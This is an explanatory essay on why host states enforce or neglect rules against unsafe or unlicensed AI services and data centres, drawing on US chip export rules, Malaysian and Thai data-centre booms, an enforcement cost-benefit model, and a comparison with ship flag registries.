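# How host states enforce, or fail to enforce, against unsafe or unlicensed AI services and computing

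## Who can act against an AI service, and what counts as under-enforcement

An AI service such as a chatbot runs on specialised chips in a data centre, and every data centre is in some state's territory. This host state can usually stop the service physically, because its officials can cut the electricity or remove the machines. They can also take milder steps, such as fining the owner, refusing a permit or setting a deadline. Enforcement covers all of these acts when officials use them to make a company obey the law.

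Only a minority of states are in this position. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the "cloud regions" (clusters of data centres) that six leading public cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, ran in October 2023, and found them in 39 countries. The companies offered graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, in 30 of these countries. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. The count is three years old and leaves out private clusters and the number of chips at each site. Even so, most governments probably deal with AI services that run on hardware in another country.

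Those governments still have some power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the United States has jurisdiction over many developers and the European Union over a market that developers want. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, borrows a three-level division of control over computing: the territory where the machines stand, the nationality of the company that runs them, and the nationality of the company that sold the chips. These levels correspond to the host state, the home state (where the company that runs the service or data centre has its headquarters) and the supplier state (which controls the chips or other inputs). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of data centres outside the United States, also mentions the country of the users, which is the market state, where residents use the service or are harmed by it. The review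 warns that several governments may claim jurisdiction over one data centre, and that a government with a claim does not necessarily control it.

### One service, six layers

Suppose a company in India has built a chatbot that answers medical questions, and most of its users live in France. The company buys its computing from a Japanese reseller, which leases servers from a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company keeps these servers, which have American chips, in a building in Malaysia owned by a Malaysian firm.

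| Layer | In the example | State with the most direct hold | What that state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | American chip company | Supplier state (United States) | Refuse export licences, stop new shipments |
| Data-centre owner | Malaysian firm | Host state (Malaysia) | Cut power, revoke permits, fine, close the site |
| Cloud company | Singaporean firm with servers in Malaysia | Host state (Malaysia) and home state (Singapore) | Malaysia can seize the servers; Singapore can fine the firm or order it to drop a customer |
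| Tenant | Japanese reseller | Home state (Japan) | Fine, demand the names of customers |
| Developer | Indian company | Home state (India) | Fine, order changes, withdraw an authorisation |
| User | Patients in France | Market state (France) | Block access, fine the developer if it has assets there |

Of these acts, only the host state's stop the machines directly. Two Thai operations against bitcoin mines show how this can work without anyone needing to understand what the machines are computing. Bitcoin mining is not AI, but the sites look similar from outside, and both are full of processors that use a very large amount of electricity. Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026) reports that investigators seized about 1,900 mining machines in July 2026, after engineers at the provincial power utility noticed unusual consumption at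 several warehouses. Nation Thailand's *Bitcoin mine in Chonburi shut down for massive electricity theft* describes another case, in which police and the same utility closed a site and took away 996 machines.

The supplier state can restrict computing in a host state without sending officials there. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the United States Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A week after the rule took effect, The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reported that the chip designer Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysian buyers.

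Chips already in Malaysia are harder to control, although the new rule covers them on paper. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation to start using installed chips to give companies from China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. This American measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that served such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).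 This threat is strongest against operators that want to buy more chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving legal duties to cloud companies, as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. A cloud company would record who uses how much computing, verify customers, and cut off those who lack a required licence or run a model that lacks one. Heim and colleagues compare it to an airline, which must check who its passengers are and refuse boarding to some of them. They think billing and basic technical data are probably enough to estimate the amount of computing and to tell training from inference (running a finished model for users). Finding out more detail, such as which data a model learned from, would require access to the customer's own code and data. So the Singaporean company could tell Malaysian officials that its Japanese customer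 runs a large inference workload, but it could say little about whether the medical advice is sound. The proposal would also help less where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, which Heim and colleagues acknowledge is common at the frontier of AI research.

Tenants can be difficult to find. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm, is at the centre of an American investigation into Nvidia chips. When reporters looked for its Indonesian subsidiary at an address in Jakarta, it was not on the building's tenant list, and a receptionist told them that it worked out of another company's office, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The United States has responded to such arrangements by widening the duty to investigate customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls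 Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that chip suppliers and data-centre operators may now have to look into their customers' customers.

India and France act on people and money. India can order the developer to change the chatbot because the developer's managers live there. France can order internet companies to block the site, though determined users will get round the block. It can also fine the developer, but a fine is of little use if the developer keeps no assets in France.

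A service also does not always have one fixed host state. *Beyond Training* describes products from several vendors that let a customer confine processing to a chosen region, and lists the current options in the AI company Anthropic's version as "us" and "global". A customer who picks "global" leaves the choice of country to the provider. If Malaysia closed the building in the example, a cloud company with spare servers elsewhere could keep the chatbot running by moving it there.

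### "Unlicensed" and "unsafe"

The word "unlicensed" can refer to a service, a building or a chip, and the law that someone has broken differs each time.

A service is unlicensed if the law requires an authorisation or registration to offer it and the provider has none. The medical chatbot would be unlicensed if French law counted it as a medical device and the developer had never applied for approval.

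A facility is unlicensed if it lacks a permit for its construction or operation. In Vineland, New Jersey, state inspectors found 62 portable generators powering a data-centre site whose operator, DataOne, had no air permits for them. Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine* reports a $1.07 million fine and an order to stop the generators unless the permits came through within 45 days. Belgian officials were harsher with Google. TechRadar's *Google ordered to stop new AI data center* reports that inspectors in Wallonia found a nearly finished building without an approved permit and told about 300 workers to stop. According to Dagens PS's *Svartbygge och 400 000 fällda träd*, the region had withdrawn the permit in August after protests about water, and has now also reported Google to prosecutors. Belgium's highest administrative court is due to decide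 on 7 January whether the building may stay.

Chips are unlicensed if someone ships or uses them without an export licence that the supplier state requires. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers that belong to a company headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports.

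A data centre can therefore comply with one government's rules while breaking another's. According to The Rakyat Post, Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that AI servers were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act, and that local data centres could make their own leasing decisions. On that basis, a Malaysian operator could rent chips to a customer the US government wanted to deny access to, without breaking Malaysian law.

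A service is unsafe if it does serious harm or carries a substantial risk of it, whether or not its provider holds the required permits and licences. The medical chatbot might recommend lethal doses even if every permit and licence in the chain was valid, and it would still be lawful if no law on medical advice applied to it. The dispute in Vineland concerns air permits and has no bearing on the models that will run there. In practice, though, a state without any AI statute can sometimes stop a dangerous service over its generators or cooling water if the operator has been careless about permits.

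### Five situations that look alike

Under-enforcement means that a state detects or punishes fewer breaches than the law in force provides for, whatever the reason. People often use the term for two things this definition excludes. One is a state letting a lawful but unsafe service run, which is a gap in the law for its legislature to fix. The other is a state not policing another state's rules. The Vanguard USA reports that the United States will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new chip rule and may respond with import restrictions or entries on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties. "Tolerate" is broader than "under-enforce" here because it includes countries that never adopted the American rule.

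It is also not always clear what a law "provides for". Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, regard full enforcement as the exception and treat discretion, a choice among options that the law leaves open, as a normal part of official work. If a statute says that a regulator may impose a fine, a warning letter is also enforcement, and a single lenient decision is little evidence of under-enforcement. They place states on a scale that runs from full enforcement, through selective enforcement (officials pick their targets by criteria that are not in the law) and forbearance (temporary leniency towards some groups), to no enforcement against anyone. This scale classifies outcomes, but the reasons for those outcomes also need to be classified.

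Suppose the medical chatbot runs for two years and nobody in the chain pays a fine. Perhaps no rule applies, as with the leasing of AI servers under Malaysian law in June 2025. Or the state may have announced that it will not enforce an existing rule, as the United States did in May 2025 with a worldwide chip-licensing scheme that stayed on its books until November 2026.

A state may also fail to enforce because it does not know about the activity. The larger Thai mining operation had been running for more than a year before the utility's engineers noticed the readings. This example may not fully fit, because investigators are looking into possible links to public servants. If an official took money to ignore the mining, someone in the state did know.

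A state may also know of a breach but be unable to act on it. An ninh Thủ đô's *Bloomberg* relays that in November 2026 Bloomberg found documents, filed with a Chinese regulator, which revealed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in China. American export controls cover sales of these chips to China, and it is unclear how they got there. If they arrived in breach of those controls, American officials now know where to look but cannot enter the data centre and remove them.

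The remaining possibility is tolerance, where the state knows of the breach and could act but does not. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, studied this in Latin American cities, where politicians withheld sanctions from street vendors and squatters to win votes. She calls it forbearance and defines it as "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law". Revocability matters because, as Dewey and colleagues observe, officials who permit a breach can return to full enforcement whenever they like, which gives them power over whoever relies on the permission. SpaceXAI may be an AI case. The company ran 69 generators without permits for a data centre near Memphis, and the federal Justice Department sided with it when opponents went to court.

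If no rule applies, there is nothing to enforce, so only the other four situations count as under-enforcement. An announced policy of non-enforcement is a choice, as tolerance is, but the government makes it publicly and for future breaches, so outsiders do not have to infer it.

Whether a case counts as under-enforcement can also change after the event. An American rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies concluded they could rent such chips to Chinese customers, and that BIS now says this was unlawful all along. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, a data centre that rented these chips to a Chinese firm in 2024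 was committing an unpunished breach, though no rule seemed to cover it at the time.

### Why an empty record proves little

The number of penalties in a year is the product of three quantities:

penalties = breaches × share of breaches detected × share of detected breaches punished

The number of penalties depends on how many breaches occur, what share of them officials detect, and what share of those they punish. Forty breaches lead to one penalty if officials detect a quarter of them and punish a tenth of those. Two breaches also lead to one penalty if officials detect both and punish one. A count of zero penalties has six possible explanations. There may be no breaches, either because no rule applies or because everyone complies, which is the explanation governments like to give. Officials may not know about any of the breaches. Or they may know about some but punish none, because they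 lack the capacity, have announced a policy of not doing so, or tolerate the breaches.

Under-enforcement is hard to identify in bank supervision, even with good data. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* examines eleven years of public enforcement actions by three American regulators. Formal actions by the Federal Reserve fell by almost half from the years before Covid to the years after. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which oversees similar state-chartered banks, they fell by a quarter, and the rate was roughly flat after adjusting for the falling number of banks. Brookings finds it hard to believe that the two groups of banks behave so differently, and concludes that the Federal Reserve has become laxer. But it cannot say whether the agency chose not to escalate the problems it found or failed to find them. Regulators also do much of their supervision through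 confidential letters, so some of the decline may be a shift from public to private action. Outsiders have less information about AI services, because evidence of actual breaches is notoriously hard to get, as Dewey and colleagues note of law enforcement in general.

### Tests that separate the five

Better evidence comes from what a state does before it reaches penalties, including whether it collects the information it would need. Customs declarations and electricity readings are ordinary administrative data, and a state can learn a fair amount from them about where large numbers of chips are. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. In the same month, his ministry was still working with customs officers to establish whether imported Nvidia servers had left the country again.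 Malaysia seems more likely to have lacked this information than to have had it and kept quiet.

However, a state can also choose not to know about breaches. Dewey and colleagues cite research on Bavaria, where politicians under pressure from tax competition between German states reduced inspections of small and medium-sized firms. Nobody in such a government needs to know of any particular breach, so this is not tolerance as defined above, but the under-enforcement is still deliberate. A state that declines information it could get with almost no effort or expense may be suspected of deliberate under-enforcement too.

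A second test, which rules out ignorance, is what a state does after someone gives it evidence. Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's subsidiary at the request of the American FBI, and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. Indonesia acted when told, though too late to find any chips. Outsiders know of the search only because an anonymous official described it to The Straits Times, so for months Indonesia would have appeared to be doing nothing. In New Jersey, inspectors saw no generators on a visit in December 2025, residents complained in February, and inspectors counted the 62 units in late July. The response was slow, but the state did follow up on the complaint. In Belgium, inspectors arrived after the environmental group Greenpeace published pictures of the continuing work. If a state still does nothing once it has good evidence, the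 explanation is incapacity or tolerance, unless no rule applied in the first place.

Comparing small offenders with large ones can help separate a state's inability to enforce from its choice not to. A state that seizes a small operator's servers has shown that it has the police and legal powers to do so, so there must be another reason if it leaves a large operator in the same position alone. The state may still be unable to enforce in a different sense, since a large company can afford years of litigation. Leniency also doesn't always favour large offenders. The vendors and squatters in Holland's study were poor, though she told Princeton Alumni Weekly that governments also often choose not to enforce laws that the rich tend to break, such as tax law.

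Applying this comparison to AI raises two complications. The American exemption for companies headquartered in the United States favours the largest cloud firms, but it is written into the rule, so officials who apply it are not enforcing selectively. Rules that treat companies equally on paper can also burden them very unequally. The fine in Vineland is about 0.003 per cent of the $33 billion deal between Microsoft and the cloud company Nebius behind the site, and one resident compared it to pocket change.

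Dewey and colleagues argue that a real lack of capacity should stay roughly constant over time, so enforcement that swings with elections or a change of government points to choice. Where the files are open, researchers can also follow individual cases from office to office, as Bozçağa and Holland (2018) did in *Enforcement Process Tracing* with squatters in Colombia and building permits in Turkey. They compare what they observe with a statistical pattern used as the counterfactual. For a data centre, the offices would be the power utility, customs, the trade ministry and the prosecutor. Reports that pile up unread at the ministry suggest too few staff. If finished closure orders wait for a minister's signature, and the minister signs them for some owners but never for others, somebody is choosing which owners to enforce against.

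## Why a host government may choose not to act

A minister who leaves a closure order unsigned may be corrupt, but he may also have concluded that his country would lose by signing it. His reasoning might run as follows:

1. The service brings the host state revenue and investment.
2. Much of the harm falls on people in other countries.
3. Enforcement costs money and may put off other investors.
4. If the host closed the service, it would move to another country and carry on from there.
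5. So the host does better to tolerate it.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to exploit this kind of reasoning much as money launderers do. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation but cannot legally do so at home. The firm could use a holding company in Bermuda to run a model licensed from Ireland in a data centre leased in Brazil, and send the profits to Guernsey. He predicts a race to the bottom among governments that compete for such business. His essay is a forecast by analogy, so it does not establish how well each premise fits the countries that host data centres today.

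### The argument as an inequality

A host that looks only to its own interests acts against a service if

d·H·(1 − m) + q·S > R + C

H is the harm the service does, d is the share of it that falls on the host's own residents, and m is the share that persists after enforcement because the service relocates. The first term is the harm to its own residents that the host prevents by acting. In the second term, q is the chance that other states penalise the host for tolerating the service, and S is the loss that penalty would cause. On the right, R is the benefits the host loses by acting, and C is the cost of enforcing.

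As a hypothetical example, suppose R is $200 million a year, C is $20 million and H is $500 million. A tenth of the harm falls at home (d = 0.1), the service would not relocate (m = 0), and no other state threatens a penalty. Acting would then spare the host's residents $50 million a year in harm but cost the host $220 million, so the host does nothing. The total harm is more than twice what the host would lose by closing the service, but $450 million of it falls on foreigners.

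Now suppose other states might impose a penalty that would cost the host 1,000 if it doesn't act. Without that threat, the host's benefit from acting falls 170 short of its cost, so the host acts once the probability of the penalty, q, exceeds 0.17, or about one in six.

If half the harm would persist through relocation (m = 0.5), the host spares its residents only 25, and q has to exceed 0.195. That is a small change, because this host had little to gain from acting in the first place. Relocation matters far more where the harm is mostly domestic:

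| Share of harm at home (d) | Share that persists (m) | Harm spared at home | Does the host act without a foreign penalty? | Chance of penalty needed if S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 50 | No | above 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 25 | No | above 0.195 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 300 | Yes | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 150 | No | above 0.07 |

In the last two rows, the host bears 60 per cent of the harm. It would close the service if the service could not reopen elsewhere, but leaves it alone if a neighbour would take it in. The neighbour may reason in the same way. Both would act if each could rely on the other to do so, since m would then fall towards zero.

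The same inequality applies to a government deciding whether to pass a rule at all. This matters for Malaysia, which until recently lacked several of the relevant rules.

### What the host stands to lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that 55 of them were operating in November 2026. The US$100 billion figure probably counts approvals rather than money already spent, because VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026) puts approved investment since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit, or about US$96 billion at the exchange rate it uses.

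Politicians may care even more about data centres' share of investment than about the amount. Data centres made up 0.4 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 and 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A trade minister who scared the industry away would lose almost half of the approved investment he could report.

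Thailand's boom is newer. It approved 34 projects worth 715.3 billion baht (about US$21 billion) between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026). On a single day in May, it approved three more worth 913 billion baht (about US$27 billion). The Thailand Board of Investment's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges* attributes 842 billion of this to TikTok. TikTok therefore accounts for more than half of the combined total, and Thai officials would presumably hesitate to shut down anything it runs. These totals are rough. For 2025, Xinhua gives 618 billion baht of approvals, whereas the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins gives 746 billion in *Data Center Investments under Thailand's Updated Incentive Criteria* (2026).

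The host keeps only part of the benefit from this investment, however. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, estimates that only about 30 per cent of the value added from capital spending stays in Malaysia, because operators import most of the equipment. Once a centre opens, about 70 per cent of its operating expenses are domestic, mainly rent and utility bills, but most of the jobs have ended by then. AMRO estimates that most centres have 30 to 50 permanent staff and provide some indirect work for outside contractors. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects 4,053 jobs from 27 projects worth 225.97 billion ringgit, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). That is about 56 million ringgit of investment per job.

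Both governments also give up much of the tax. In Malaysia, a new data-centre company can deduct 60 or 100 per cent of its qualifying capital spending from its taxable income, according to *Guidelines and Procedures for the Application of Digital Ecosystem Acceleration (DESAC) Scheme* (2024) from MIDA, the country's investment agency. With the full allowance, a company that spends a billion ringgit on buildings and servers pays no income tax on its first billion of income. Companies can instead choose a tax rate of 10 or 15 per cent. Thailand exempts highly efficient data centres from corporate income tax for eight years and others for five, up to the amount invested, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Competition keeps these offers generous. India now promises a zero rate for 20 years, according to The Nation Thailand's *India’s 20-year 0% data centre tax cut will not dent Thai investment*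 (2026), although the Thai investment board says it has lost no projects to India so far.

Data centres also strain power and water supplies. By December 2024 those in Malaysia had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts, about 40 per cent of the generating capacity of the peninsula, where most Malaysians live. AMRO estimates that every 100 megawatts of data centre needs around 4.2 million litres of water a day. The 117 approved projects now have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). They may never draw that much, because operators reserve electricity early to secure the price, but the utility has to plan for it.

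In *AI and climate considerations*, a paper for the Malaysian think tank ISIS, Zaikariah and Loo warn that Malaysia may end up subsidising foreign companies' computing without a comparable return in local innovation. If they are right, the true R is well below what the investment figures suggest. A government may still act as if R were large, because the firms that profit from the investment are easier to organise than households that pay slightly more for electricity. Construction firms such as Gamuda and Sunway Construction share in contracts worth a record 18.2 billion ringgit in 2026, and they know exactly what they would lose from a slowdown.

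R also includes only what the host would lose by acting against one service. If Malaysian officials made a data centre evict a tenant, the building and its electricity contract would remain. An investment banker told The Straits Times in November 2026 that, according to operators, demand still exceeded supply, so another tenant might take the space quite soon. The loss would be comparable to the headline figures only if the service filled the whole site, as TikTok's might, or if the eviction deterred other investors.

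### Where the harm falls

Data centres do two kinds of harm, and Malaysia has treated them very differently. The buildings affect people nearby through dust, noise, and demand for water and power. The computing inside can cause harm anywhere, and when a Chinese company rents American chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, it is the US government that objects.

Malaysian officials have been fairly strict about the local harms of data centres. Johor rejected around 30 per cent of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably, according to AMRO. CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* reports that the state has since stopped approving the two most water-intensive classes of data centre, which can use up to 50 million litres a day. Johor residents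 complained about dust and breathing problems, and in February 2026 they held the country's first protest against a data centre. In Selangor, the richest state, a project went on hold after neighbours objected to noise, heat and traffic. Thailand has set up a committee under its energy minister that screens proposals for power and environmental impact before investors can apply for tax relief, according to Zawya's *Thailand Approves $1.99 Billion in New Investment*.

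Malaysian law has placed far fewer requirements on the computing itself. Data centres have not had to tell the government who their end users are, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. MIDA's guidelines for tax relief require set levels of investment, Malaysian staff on decent salaries, training for local suppliers and some green technology, but none of the listed conditions concerns who uses the computing or what for.

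This contrast fits the premise well, since the same governments are strict where d is close to one and show little interest where it is close to zero. But the evidence is imperfect, because refusing a permit for an unbuilt project is easier than closing a working one, and dust is easier to notice than misuse of a server. Many AI services would also harm the host's own residents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Malay, for example, would probably have a large share of its victims in Malaysia, so the second premise would not hold for it.

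### What enforcement costs, and whether the service would move

C depends on what officials need to know. They can meter water and electricity, but a rule about workloads, the tasks that the computers perform, is much harder to police. For about two years Malaysia has turned away data centres unrelated to AI, but Zaikariah and Loo argue that it cannot enforce this policy because neither the government nor the operators know what the machines are doing. The trade ministry also lacks details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst quoted there says that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A disclosure law would be hard to introduce, but once it existed each further case would be easier to handle.

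Some enforcement already takes little effort. A company in Malaysia loses its reduced tax rate in any year it fails to meet the minimum conditions, and Thai projects must complete their training and supplier plans before they can use the exemption. A condition about customers could work the same way, without anyone having to seize servers.

One good piece of evidence supports the claim that the service would only move elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Johor received US$35 billion of investment as a result, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Now that Malaysia is tightening its own scrutiny, an analyst at the property firm Savills reports more interest in Thailand. New projects clearly do go elsewhere, although companies that threaten to leave have an interest in exaggerating.

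The value of m depends on the kind of harm. When a project moved from Singapore to Johor, its demand for water and electricity moved too, so Singapore got all the relief it wanted. For this kind of harm, m is close to zero, however mobile the investment is. But an online fraud service can reach the same victims in Singapore from either side of the border. The relocation argument is therefore strongest for harms that travel over the internet. Even then, it holds only if a neighbour is willing to host the service and has spare chips, and the service may lose time and customers in the move.

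Singapore's pause also applied only to data centres that nobody had started building, so it provides little evidence of how an operator responds when a government turns against one that is already full of machines.

### What a foreign penalty changes

Malaysia's position changed quickly in November 2026. On 10 November its trade minister said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the cloud firm Megaspeed, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. The ministry then had MIDA tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. By then the minister had also told operators that they "should not operate in Malaysia" if they were not prepared to comply with American rules.

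The Malaysian government was also responding to news coverage and police inquiries, so the blacklist may not fully explain its actions. But the potential cost of tolerance had become clear. Banking executives told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and one said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had opened a probe into it. These losses belong under S rather than R, because investors feared American measures against lax oversight more than they feared Malaysian enforcement.

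However large a penalty is, it gives a host a reason to act only if tolerating a breach makes the penalty more likely. q should therefore measure that extra risk. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026) reports that when Nvidia halted AI server shipments to Malaysia under the new American rule, it also halted them to Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia. Thailand would have fared no better if it had spent the previous year policing re-exports. For a host to have a reason to be strict, the supplier state must be able to tell strict hosts from lenient ones and treat them differently.

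### Three objections

Several bodies share responsibility within a host government, though the argument treats them as a single decision-maker. In Malaysia, the trade ministry collects customer data, the Digital Ministry is drafting a data-centre bill that it expects to table in 2027, and the trade minister refers questions about the police investigation to the home minister. State governments handle many of the local complaints. Each of these bodies would weigh the inequality differently. The loss of R directly affects an investment agency, for example, but a water regulator has no reason to care about it.

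This objection changes the argument more than it refutes it, because the outcome depends on who has to agree. Thailand's new screening committee gives the energy minister a say before the tax incentives begin, which makes refusals over electricity supply more likely. Where no office is clearly responsible for a problem, a breach can continue without anyone having chosen to tolerate it, even if the inaction can look deliberate from outside. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, finds that Malaysia never had a full policy for the sector and secured its largest investments through improvised steps, which left its strategy incoherent.

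A second objection is that a company cannot move a completed data centre. Before construction, the company can choose among countries, so the host has to compete for it. Once the company has spent its money on a building and a grid connection, the host can ask for more. Economists who study foreign investment call this the obsolescing bargain. Malaysia seems to be using some of this bargaining power. A new electricity tariff in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10 to 14 per cent, according to AMRO. In October 2026 the trade minister told Parliament that operators would have to pay for electricity they had contracted for, even if they did not use it. The government is also considering higher prices for large consumers.

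The host has less control over the contents of the building than over the building itself. Servers can be moved, and in colocation they belong to the tenant. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, which gives it some control over the hardware, but a tenant can still leave its machines behind and move its work to others abroad. Operators also need new chips every few years, so the host needs them to stay willing to reinvest. Of Malaysia's 117 approved projects, 62 are not yet operating, and their owners can still withdraw if they dislike how the government treats the other 55. Each finished building adds to the host's bargaining power, but that power is not secure while the host still wants more of them.

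The third objection is that enforcing the law also attracts investment. AMRO lists investors' greater confidence in Malaysia's legal enforcement, especially of data privacy, among the reasons the country became a major hub. If so, R could fall when enforcement is lax. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told The Straits Times that tougher controls gave Malaysia a chance to present itself as a secure destination.

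Whether a host government acts depends heavily on which laws investors want enforced. A cloud company wants courts that uphold its contracts and officials who protect its customers' data. It has less reason to want inspectors who ask who those customers are, and strong privacy protection may even make the inspectors' work harder. A government could therefore keep a reputation for order while tolerating a good deal of unsafe or unlicensed computing. It can no longer do both once lenders start to regard an unpoliced tenant as a financial risk, as they did in Malaysia in November 2026.

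### Open ship registries

Merchant shipping is a much older test of the argument. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for the ship's safety. An open registry accepts ships from owners with little other connection to the country. Nussbaum notes that a disproportionate share of large ships is registered in a few small states, such as Panama and Liberia. Owners choose these "flags of convenience" to avoid taxes, costly safety requirements and rules on working conditions, and in his account the states profit handsomely.

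The premises fit shipping better than they fit data centres. A ship registry earns fees when a ship joins and for as long as it stays. The ship may never visit the country whose flag it flies, so a sinking or an oil spill usually harms somebody else, and d is close to zero. If the registry becomes strict, the owner can register elsewhere with little more than paperwork, so m is close to one. On these facts alone, a registry would have almost no reason to enforce anything.

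Countries where the ships dock, which Nussbaum does not discuss, can inspect them under port-state control. Officials board a foreign ship, check its condition and papers, and can detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate these inspections in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, and authorities in Asia and the Pacific signed a similar agreement in Tokyo in 1993. The Paris authorities share their results and rank flags as white, grey or black according to how often they detain each flag's ships. They inspect ships from badly ranked flags more often. Detention costs owners money, so a lenient registry becomes less attractive to the owners who pay its fees.

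Inspection of this kind makes a penalty for tolerance likely and reduces the revenue that tolerance brings in. Some of the largest open registries, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands, have spent years on the Paris white list, so a registry can depend on foreign owners' fees and still keep a good safety record. It is harder to say how much of this is due to inspection, because insurers also put pressure on owners and a detention record contains only the defects that inspectors find.

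The comparison with computing fails for port inspections. A ship has to enter the ports of countries it could harm, where officials can board it. French officials cannot detain servers in Johor when a chatbot running on them gives a French patient bad advice. A service can also change its host state without moving any hardware, by renting machines in another country, much as a ship can change its flag.

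Other differences favour the regulator. A registry may never see the ships it is responsible for, whereas a host state has the data centre on its own soil and can cut the power. Nussbaum argues that if owners can escape regulation with ships, which are huge and easy to track, it must be even harder to control something digital. This argument is persuasive for a small model that runs on a few machines, but less so for a service that needs a 100-megawatt building, which is as hard to hide as a ship and cannot be moved.

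Chip supply is the closest equivalent in computing to a port where ships are inspected. Data centres need new chips every few years, and the state that controls the supply can refuse them. But ships are inspected in dozens of countries, which look for broadly the same defects, while the sale of most advanced chips depends on the permission of one government with its own strategic aims. American officials ask who the customer is and where its headquarters are, so a company whose chatbot recommends lethal doses could still be allowed to buy chips.

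## What providers weigh when they choose a host and decide whether to comply

A government that tolerates a service for fear of losing it is guessing that the provider would leave if the rules were enforced. But a provider decides where to put its hardware separately from whether to obey the rules that apply to its service. Moving the hardware often doesn't change those rules, because many of them depend on where the users are. The medical chatbot would owe its French patients the same duties whether its server was in Thailand or Malaysia.

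### Choosing a country

Electricity is usually the first constraint on a large data centre. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) reports that industry guidance now lists power, grid connections, water, climate risk and regulatory friction as the main limits on new sites. "Regulatory friction" probably refers more to permits and land use than to AI laws.

Companies also choose locations for different reasons. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) estimates that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and taxes favour them, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and good network connections. Regulation therefore seems to affect where some of the largest companies build, although the estimate doesn't separate its effect from that of taxes.

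Network delay restricts providers' choice of host less than it once did. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal from Paris to Kuala Lumpur and back needs roughly 100 milliseconds. That delay matters little for a chatbot, which takes seconds to write an answer, or for training a model, when no user is waiting. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models companies building data centres where resources are plentiful and sending work there over the network. In the model, construction costs fall by 44 to 47 per cent and energy costs by 17 to 20 per cent. Halving the permitted delay from 100 to 50 milliseconds raises the share of capacity that still comes online late by only about 3 per cent. The model leaves out data security and energy security, which might keep some of this work at home.

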